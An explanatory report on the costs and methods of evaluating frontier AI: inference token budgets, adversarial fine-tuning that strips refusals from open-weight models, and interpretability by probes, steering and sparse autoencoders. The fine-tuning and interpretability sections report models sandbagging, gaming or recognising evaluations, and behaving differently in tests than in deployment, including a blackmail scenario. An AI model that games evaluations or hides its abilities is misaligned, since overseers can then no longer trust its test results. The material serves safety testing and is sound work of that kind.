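The clearest case for large budgets is *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study that AISI and the security firm Irregular published in March 2026. Each organization ran older and newer models on part of its private collection of cyber tasks, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can fit that much text in its context window, so AISI used compaction, which replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary, and Irregular used a similar method.

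Models from November 2025 onward made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those common in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If this continued, solving another 8% of the tasks would take another fivefold increase, to 250 million tokens per run.

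The individual runs were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Most runs probably ended well short of the 50-million-token cap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or $0.85 per million tokens. At that price, $10 buys about 12 million tokens, a quarter of the cap.

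### The same test on other subjects

AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to public benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions.

The full paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports much smaller gains for software, because it starts from the largest budget that other testers commonly use. For TerminalBench they estimate that budget at 7.3 million tokens, and raising it to 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. The gains were much larger on benchmarks where the usual budgets are small: 11.7 points on FrontierMath between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam between 64,000 and 5 million.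 Those last two figures are averages over models whose gains differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within 16,000 tokens, and continuing to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

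To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*slope = [S(limit) − S(limit ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2*

A curve counted as still rising if its slope was at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks met that condition at 50 million tokens, as did all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. But the condition is easy to meet, because one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling. With five runs of each of the 71 hacking tasks, two late successes in 355 runs are enough. A model whose curve is still rising may therefore have a great deal of undetected ability or almost none.

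### How tokens grow with the length of the task

Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes at a fixed success rate. AISI uses 80%. In the July results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend in progress over the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

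The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the task set in the spring, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight or more. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

Behind the longer horizons is a relationship between human time and tokens. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the cheapest successful run of each by any model. The results fit a power law:

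*tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0*

The constant *c* depends on the kind of task. Doubling a task's length doubles the tokens it needs if *b* is 1, and increases them by about 62% if *b* is 0.7. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated corporate break-in, The Last Ones, would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

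More tokens remove only one cause of failure, though. If *b* were 1 and token budgets were the only limit on agents, 20 times as many tokens should have allowed tasks 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The power law describes the luckiest run on each task, whereas an 80% horizon requires the agent to succeed 80% of the time.

As of July, AISI hadn't published the paper on the power law, and its illustration of the result is hard to reconcile with the formula. AISI says that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. But if an hour takes 2 million tokens, the formula gives at most 80 million for a 40-hour week. Two other cases also suggest a lower figure. Scaling up The Last Ones in proportion gives 60 million tokens for 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks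 every time with only 2.5 million tokens each, which would scale to about 12 million for a week.

Human time is a poor guide to how many tokens an individual task needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' ratings of how long coding tasks would take a human with the tokens that agents used on them, and found a modest rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. These ratings cover a much narrower range of task lengths than AISI's data, so both findings can be right. An examiner may be able to use the power law to choose between budgets of 5 million and 50 million tokens, but not to determine whether a particular task needs 5 million or 8 million.

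### MirrorCode

The largest token budgets in published tests are those for *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original and read the documentation, and its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, some hidden. Most attempts reported in the paper had a budget of 1 billion tokens. For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

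Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $0.85 per million tokens, $251 would buy about 300 million tokens, or 17 to 150 million per week of human work, again well short of billions. One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

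According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. On that budget, any agent would have failed at gotree, regardless of its ability. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, which could inflate their scores, but they also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized.

These sums are small compared with the cost of the work they replace. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending that rises because agents take on larger jobs from spending that rises relative to what a person would cost on the same job. The gotree run is an example of the first. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, even the low estimate of two weeks comes to $8,000, about 32 times what the agent cost. A budget of several hundred million tokens is realistic for a job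 of that size.

### The bill for 1,000 runs

Suppose an examiner runs each of 100 tasks 10 times, for 1,000 runs in total. The table shows the maximum cost at three token budgets, assuming every run uses its full budget. The first two price columns use AISI's July 2026 figures of $0.85 per million tokens for Opus 4.6 and $0.46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The last uses $1.35 for Claude Fable 5.2, calculated from Artificial Analysis' token counts at November prices with 90% of the input cached.

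| Token budget per run | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $1,150 | $2,125 | $3,375 |
| 10 million | $4,600 | $8,500 | $13,500 |
| 50 million | $23,000 | $42,500 | $67,500 |

The actual bill should be lower, because successful runs stop early and some agents give up. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the 50-million-token test would cost $10,000. Average use can be far below the cap. In SWE-Marathon, a set of large programming projects, agents had budgets of around a billion tokens, but ZenML (2026) reports an average of 31 million per run and a maximum of 877 million.

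Tasks that take a person a week need a larger budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, and scaling that in proportion to a 40-hour week gives 200 million. A thousand runs would then cost up to $170,000 with Opus 4.6 and up to $270,000 with Fable 5.2. If AISI's figure of "billions" is right, even 1 billion tokens per run would raise those limits to $850,000 and $1.35 million.

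Few examiners would run 100 week-long tasks ten times each, and writing that many tasks would be a large project. Epoch AI runs each of the 30 tasks on its leaderboard three times. If all 90 attempts cost as much as the $2,600 run, testing one model would cost $234,000; at the price of the gotree run, it would be about $23,000. An examiner can launch many runs at once, but spending more won't shorten a 19-day run.

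A cheaper design is to start with a small budget and repeat only the failures with a larger one. Lyptus Research, a safety firm, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the failures with 10 million tokens. The initial budget was 2 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But the reruns also gave the model a second attempt at each failed task, and some of those attempts would have succeeded with the original budget. An examiner can avoid this problem by saving each failed run and continuing it from where it stopped.

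### Where more tokens made little difference

METR found much less of the same effect on its software tasks. In late 2025 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

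The age of the models doesn't fully explain this. Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models whose results were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks, though AISI's test for improvement was easy to pass. So the difference probably comes from the tasks or the scaffold. A hacking agent can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked and try another. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all the failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and more tokens would only have produced more repetitions of it.

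METR's researchers are unsure how far their result extends. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by the METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr, reports that the team expected scores on RE-Bench, its machine-learning research tests, to flatten as agents made more attempts, but they kept rising. Scores within a single long attempt did usually flatten. The post also describes PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Longer runs tend to score higher, but several models stop after two to four hours on average. Raising the limit doesn't help an agent that quits early, though different instructions may.

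That makes it hard to separate the model from its scaffold. AISI acknowledges that it can't tell from its March study how much of the gain came from each. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold throughout, so a flat curve in their results could reflect the limits of that scaffold. METR compared OpenAI's own Codex scaffold with its usual one and got mixed results. The choice made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold. METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for the second comparison. Still, a gap that large means that a poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable at any budget.

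### Deciding when to stop

Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success:

*cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes*

The number of tokens spent per success is very high at a very small budget, because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. AISI and Irregular both found this minimum on their harder tasks and suggest using it to choose a budget.

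The dip is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but stopping a safety examination there is risky. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At $0.85 per million tokens, 100 attempts at the smaller budget cost at most $170, or $34 per success. At the larger budget, the 70 failures alone cost $2,975 if they all reach the limit, so each success costs at least $99. An examiner who chose the budget with the lower cost per success would report a 5% success rate. But an attacker with a valuable target would pay $99, and might have time for only one attempt.

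AISI's other idea, the minimum informative budget, is better suited to claims of inability. It's the smallest budget at which a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, so one lucky run isn't enough. AISI was still working on the definition in July and has not proposed a standard number. An examiner can already apply the principle by checking whether the last doubling of the budget brought any new tasks within reach.

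Examiners have to determine the budget for each model they test, because newer models make better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, levelled off early as the token budget grew, while those of later models mostly kept improving. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. AISI still uses a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, so that it can compare old and new models, but it acknowledges that the results understate what the new ones can do.

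The reason each failed run ended also indicates whether a larger budget might help, and recording it requires no extra resources. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were right, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget might turn some of those TerminalBench failures into successes. For the SWE-Bench Pro failures, the examiner would do better to try another scaffold or fresh attempts.

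Fresh attempts are worth trying even when the curve is completely flat. HealthBench had the clearest plateau, yet dividing the same tokens among ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore give better answers than a single long run showed. An examiner should spend part of the budget on fresh attempts before reporting that a model can't do something.

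## What does adversarial fine-tuning of a frontier-scale model require?

A larger token budget doesn't help when a model refuses the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Anyone can download and alter gpt-oss, so the score after further training is the better guide to the risk of releasing it.

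*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that tests that only feed text in and read text out give a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and it calls adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model can filter what users send and receive, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters out.

The same technique can reveal whether a model is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score doesn't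 prove sandbagging. An examiner who only wants to know how capable the model can become doesn't need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

### Updating every weight

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes when the model runs. Training it in the ordinary way takes far more, because the chips have to hold several other numbers for each weight. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual count for Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight):

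*memory = parameters × (2 + 2 + 4 + 8) bytes = parameters × 16 bytes*

Of the 16 bytes stored for each weight, 2 hold the weight itself in 16 bits, and 2 hold its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed. Another 4 hold a more precise copy of the weight, because rounding to 16 bits would wipe out many small updates. The last 8 hold two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte count.

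At 16 bytes per parameter, training all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 takes 44.8 terabytes of memory, which fills 560 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 70 machines. Renting them at the late-November index price of $2.95 per GPU-hour would cost $1,652 an hour, or about $1.2 million for 30 days. B300s hold 288 gigabytes each, so 156 would be enough. Renting whole machines would bring that to 160, at $1,736 an hour. Activations need additional memory. Some optimizers use less memory, but even at 8 bytes per parameter the model would need 280 H100s.

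The training requires little computation. Training on 10 million tokens takes 10 million × 624 billion FLOP, or about 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed would need 17 hours, and 560 would finish in under two minutes. The examiner would rent 70 machines for their memory and pay mostly for the hours spent loading the model and finding faults.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, it learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), and the model then uses:

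*W + B × A*

The rank *r* sets the size of the adapter. Full training adjusts all 64 million numbers in an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix. At rank 16, LoRA adjusts 16 × (8,000 + 8,000) = 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer data. A one-gigabyte adapter stored in 16 bits has 500 million parameters and takes about 8 gigabytes to train, a tenth of one H100's memory. Most adapters are only megabytes in size, according to *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, a July 2026 post by Fireworks AI, which sells training services. The frozen model and the activations must also fit in memory, but the 32 H100s that Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3 had about 1,000 gigabytes to spare. They cost $94.40 an hour, about one-seventeenth of the price of the 560-chip cluster. Using them for training assumes that the software can work with the compressed 4-bit weights. If it needs 16-bit weights,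 the frozen model alone takes 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of 70 H100s.

LoRA also reduces compute by about a third, from 6 FLOP per active parameter per token to about 4, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

It is less clear whether an adapter can do everything full training can. Thinking Machines says on the web page for *Tinker*, another rented training service, that LoRA learns as well as full training with the right set-up. Fireworks AI recommends LoRA for changes in behavior, but says full training is still needed when the target is broad or really new, such as a new domain or many unrelated tasks at once. Both companies sell LoRA training, so neither is neutral. If Fireworks AI is right, LoRA should usually be enough to find out whether a model is refusing or holding back, since the ability is already there, but it is a weaker test of how much new ability a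 determined group could add.

### Renting the training

An examiner can rent LoRA training by the token, without managing any chips. Fireworks AI listed these prices per million tokens on November 23, 2026, for three of the largest models it trains:

| Model | Reading new text | Rereading cached text | Writing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $10.87 | $2.17 | $27.11 | $32.55 |
| Muse Spark Open | $6.19 | $1.24 | $15.48 | $18.58 |
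| GLM 5.3 | $4.86 | $0.97 | $12.15 | $14.58 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the simpler kind, the examiner supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training* suggests hundreds of examples, or roughly 10 million tokens or more. Training Kimi K3 on 10 million tokens costs $326, about the price of renting the 32 H100s for three and a half hours. Few teams could get a model this size running on rented machines in that time, let alone train it.

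Together AI, a competitor of Fireworks AI, didn't offer training for Kimi K3 at the end of November. It charged $15 per million tokens for the older Kimi K2.6, $40 for GLM-5.2 and $2.50 for gpt-oss-120b. Training GLM-5.2 there cost nearly three times as much as training its successor at Fireworks AI, so comparing sellers is worthwhile.

Most training services offer only LoRA fine-tuning, as Fireworks AI points out in promoting its own full-parameter training, which costs $15 an hour per B300 GPU. Kimi K3 needs 160 of these GPUs, which would cost $2,400 an hour, or $57,600 a day, but a new paying account has a quota of 32 GPUs.

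### Reinforcement learning

Supervised training is a poor way to find the limits of a model's ability because someone has to write or collect the correct answers first. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. Each round of this is called a step, and the updated model starts the next one with a new batch of tasks.

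Every step therefore contains a small inference sweep. The cost of a run of reinforcement learning is roughly:

*cost = steps × tasks per step × attempts per task × (cost of one attempt + cost of training on it)*

In a July post, Fireworks AI put the price of a small demonstration run on Kimi K3, with 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens, at about $65. An examiner might instead train for 100 steps, with 32 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 25,600 attempts. If the model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt costs $0.54 to generate and $0.65 to train on, so the whole run costs about $30,500.

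Agents cost more because they reread their transcripts as they work. If each attempt also takes in 20,000 tokens of tool output and rereads 800,000 cached tokens, the cost rises from $1.19 to $3.80 per attempt, or about $97,000 per run. The first run rarely has the best settings, so a more realistic plan would be five runs, costing $150,000 to $490,000 in total. The examiner also has to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

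The tasks and graders may be harder to get than the money. Fireworks AI says that fewer than 100 prompts are often enough if the customer has an evaluator that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Hacking exercises are easy to grade because software can check whether the agent found a hidden string. Biology usually needs specialists. For one of their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues had PhD-level experts write out more than 100 laboratory protocols that the experts had used themselves and that weren't available online. After checks, 52 protocols were good enough, with three questions each. Another 12 experts then answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline.

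Someone also has to operate the training system. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* explains that much of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and that chips can sit idle while a few long attempts finish. The software that generates the attempts is also normally separate from the software that trains the model, and the two must compute nearly identical numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Such errors can ruin the training while everything appears to work, and an examiner who doesn't notice them will conclude that the model couldn't learn.

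A rented service handles much of this work, but someone still has to choose the tasks, graders and settings. Fireworks AI offers to supply researchers to do that, and quotes 6 to 10 weeks for a finished model. It also lets customers keep their graders and test environments on their own machines, which is useful when the tests are sensitive. The examiner still has to secure the altered model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

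The most detailed published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace and colleagues carried out before the model's release in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the study's two aims, which were to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means the model could give a novice meaningful help toward creating a known threat.

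Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who couldn't afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical skill, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. That budget is generous for a model with 120 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 1.92 terabytes of memory, or 24 H100s, which $1 million would rent for about 19 months at November 2026 prices. The same sum would rent the 560 chips needed for Kimi K3 for 25 days.

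They made one version that almost never refused, then trained further versions for hacking and for biology with web browsing. They mainly compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, where possible, human experts.

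Training improved gpt-oss a great deal in biology, partly because it stopped refusing. But the trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests another open model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

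Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 hacking exercises and kept a professional-level set for the final test, where scores rose slightly, within the margin of error. None of the other methods they tried added more than 4 percentage points. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

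OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, and the company released it. The comparison with other open models is less solid than the one with o3 because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do in the worst case. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release. But if each developer justifies a release by pointing to models already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

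### Since 2025

Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model with reported tests of this kind before release, and found little shared infrastructure for running them. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things developers should test. Progress on sandbagging has been more tangible, as the auditing games team released its five models through AISI's code repository so other examiners can practice on them.

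The bigger change is that more people can now do the training. In 2025 OpenAI assumed that only a sophisticated attacker would have strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, but companies now rent it out by the token. Harvey, a legal-software company, used Fireworks AI's service to train Kimi K3 and raised the model's score on a benchmark of long legal tasks from 10.8% to 19.7%. An outside examiner can rent the same service, and so can an attacker, unless the seller notices what the training is for.

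### Closed models

An outsider can't adversarially fine-tune a closed model without the developer's help. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI also retrained its own closed model, o4-mini, to check whether filtering biology data out of gpt-oss's training data had made much difference.

Some developers sell fine-tuning of selected closed models. The customer uploads examples or a grader, the developer does the training, and the customer can use the resulting model but never receives the weights. The developer chooses which models and methods to offer and may leave out its strongest model. It may also screen the data for unsafe material, as OpenAI said it would when it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Screening is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it also blocks examiners whose tests need such data. They are left mostly with harmless training, such as fine-tuning a model on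 ordinary mathematics or programming to see whether it has been performing below its ability. Other training requires a special agreement, under which the developer might run the training itself or provide access to a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

### When training finds nothing

Fine-tuning that produces a dangerous ability shows that the model can have it, but a failure to produce one may mean either that the model is incapable or that the examiner didn't try hard enough. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own training system, yet they write that they may have fallen short because their training sets were small and incomplete, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

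Later work on the gpt-oss models suggests that they had room to improve. Thinking Machines reports that one customer raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on professional office tasks from 5% to 25%, and another raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b's from 3.1% to 17.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Neither test measured hacking, but Wallace and colleagues had attributed the flat hacking scores mainly to the models' general weaknesses as agents, and thought that OpenAI's earlier training had left little to gain in that area. Their negative result probably holds better for the methods of mid-2025 than for those of late 2026.

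An examiner may also stop fine-tuning too soon. In Fireworks AI's demonstrations, Kimi K3 mastered an arithmetic game in about ten steps when it got partial credit for coming close, but it took longer to start improving on a navigation puzzle that rewarded only complete success. Tests of dangerous abilities often reward only complete success too, so an examiner with money for only a few steps may stop before the model starts to improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that the content of the training data also makes a large difference, and that a full worst-case test should cover other ways of altering a model too.

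An examiner can check whether the fine-tuning was adequate by trying the same training on a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers have built "password-locked" models for this purpose, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes them as a common testbed for methods of recovering withheld ability. Failure to find a hidden ability in the real model is more convincing if the same training unlocks a password-locked model, and means very little if it doesn't. Even then, a model that learned to hide its ability by itself might be harder to unlock.

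The examiner should also publish the number of training steps, the size of the training set, the compute used and the learning curve. A score that was still rising at the last step is weak evidence of the model's limit, as is a score that was still rising when an agent ran out of tokens. A flat curve after $100,000 of training is better evidence than one after $65, but it doesn't rule out a higher score by an attacker with $1 million and better data.

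## What does interpretability on frontier-scale weights require?

Researchers who test or fine-tune a model judge it by what it writes. Interpretability researchers study its activations, which may reveal something the text doesn't, for instance that the model recognized a test and behaved better because of it. This work requires the weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments. Small models are an imperfect substitute. *vLLM-Lens*, AISI's description of a tool it released in April 2026, mentions that AISI found the Chinese model GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gaming evaluations and found that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) could recognize them. AISI did not see the same in smaller models.

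The four main interpretability methods, from cheapest to most expensive, are probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. On a trillion-parameter model, a probe takes a few dollars of compute, and circuit tracing could take more than $100,000.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, and most interpretability work starts with this list. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, each have 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers per token.

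### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as lying. The examiner collects examples of the model lying and of the model being honest, records the activations at one layer, and fits one weight to each number:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₁₆₈a₇₁₆₈ + b*

A high score from a lie-detection probe means the model is probably lying. A laptop can fit the probe's 7,169 numbers in seconds. If the examiner keeps one activation per example, 10,000 examples take up 143 megabytes. Running the large model on the texts accounts for nearly all the cost, and even that is small. AISI timed three lie-detection probes on 371 role-played conversations. The last column shows the cost of its runs at the late-November index price of $2.95 per H100-hour.

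| Model | Parameters | H100s | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | $0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | $0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | $2.65 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | $5.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | $3.49 |

The actual bill would be higher because the examiner also pays for the chips while loading the model and fixing faults, but renting 16 H100s for a full day costs only $1,133.

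It is hard to know what the probe detects. If all the examples of lying come from role-play, it may have learned to recognize role-play instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to check. It uses a model that writes a special marker in some runs, and treats the marker as the true label for whether the model thinks it's in a test. The study uses ten probes to predict the marker from activations recorded at 11 points in the text before it appears. Each probe is scored by the probability that it ranks a random run with the marker above a random run without it. The study runs the same test on an "activation oracle", a language model that takes an activation as input and answers a question about it in words.

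### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. The examiner averages the activations over one set of texts, such as ordinary requests, and subtracts the average over a contrasting set, such as obvious tests. The difference is a steering vector, which the examiner adds at a chosen layer:

*new activation = old activation + α × steering vector*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to make six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, more or less aware of being in an evaluation.

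Steering is useful to an examiner who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model that the researchers had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. With the steering vector added, the model acted during an evaluation as if it were deployed.

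The result is easy to misread, though. AISI tried the same approach on GLM-5 in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, vectors unrelated to evaluations changed the model's behavior as much as the intended ones did. An examiner who had tried only the intended vector might have concluded that the model was hiding how it truly behaves, when almost any disturbance of that size would have changed the model's behavior.

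Steering costs more than probing because it requires control vectors and because the model has to generate new text for every setting, whereas a probe can work on existing text. Suppose an examiner tries one intended vector and ten unrelated control vectors at five strengths each, with 200 runs of 5,000 tokens per setting. That makes 55 settings and 55 million tokens. If 16 H100s generate 2,000 tokens per second in total, the job takes 7.6 hours and costs about $360.

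Large reasoning models also respond to steering in unexpected ways. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a 2025 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes experiments on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Steering R1 from the start of its reasoning failed. Steering worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Steering some features too strongly made R1 revert to its original behavior before it became incoherent. An examiner who tried only one starting point and one strength could easily have concluded that steering had no effect.

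### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the examiner has examples of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It turns each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form:

*features = σ(W_enc × activation + b_enc)*

*reconstruction = W_dec × features + b_dec*

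The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each active feature, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features out of many thousands. The examiner then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and tries to identify what they have in common.

The training cost follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The encoder and the decoder each have *width × features* parameters, so:

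*training work ≈ 12 × width × features FLOP per token*

Training an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations 7,168 numbers wide takes 5.6 billion FLOP per token. Running Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, takes about 64 billion FLOP per token, eleven times as much. The two are equal at about 744,000 features. With 34 million features, training the autoencoder takes 46 times as much computing as running the model. Software that skips the inactive features can reduce the computing needed for training considerably.

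Interpreting the features costs extra. In the usual automated method, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and inactive, writes an explanation, and then uses the explanation to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If this takes 5,000 tokens per feature at $1 per million tokens, labeling costs about $330 for 65,536 features and $170,000 for 34 million. Examiners can avoid most of this cost by labeling only the features that are active in the transcripts they care about.

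### When storage dominates

At two bytes per number, one token's activations at one layer take up 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes. A billion tokens therefore take about 14.3 terabytes per layer, or 875 terabytes for all 61 layers.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model, using activations collected from one layer for 3 billion tokens. By the formula, the activations should take 43 terabytes, and after compression they took about 33. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished collecting them in six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,416 on H100s or $3,302 on H200s at late-November prices.

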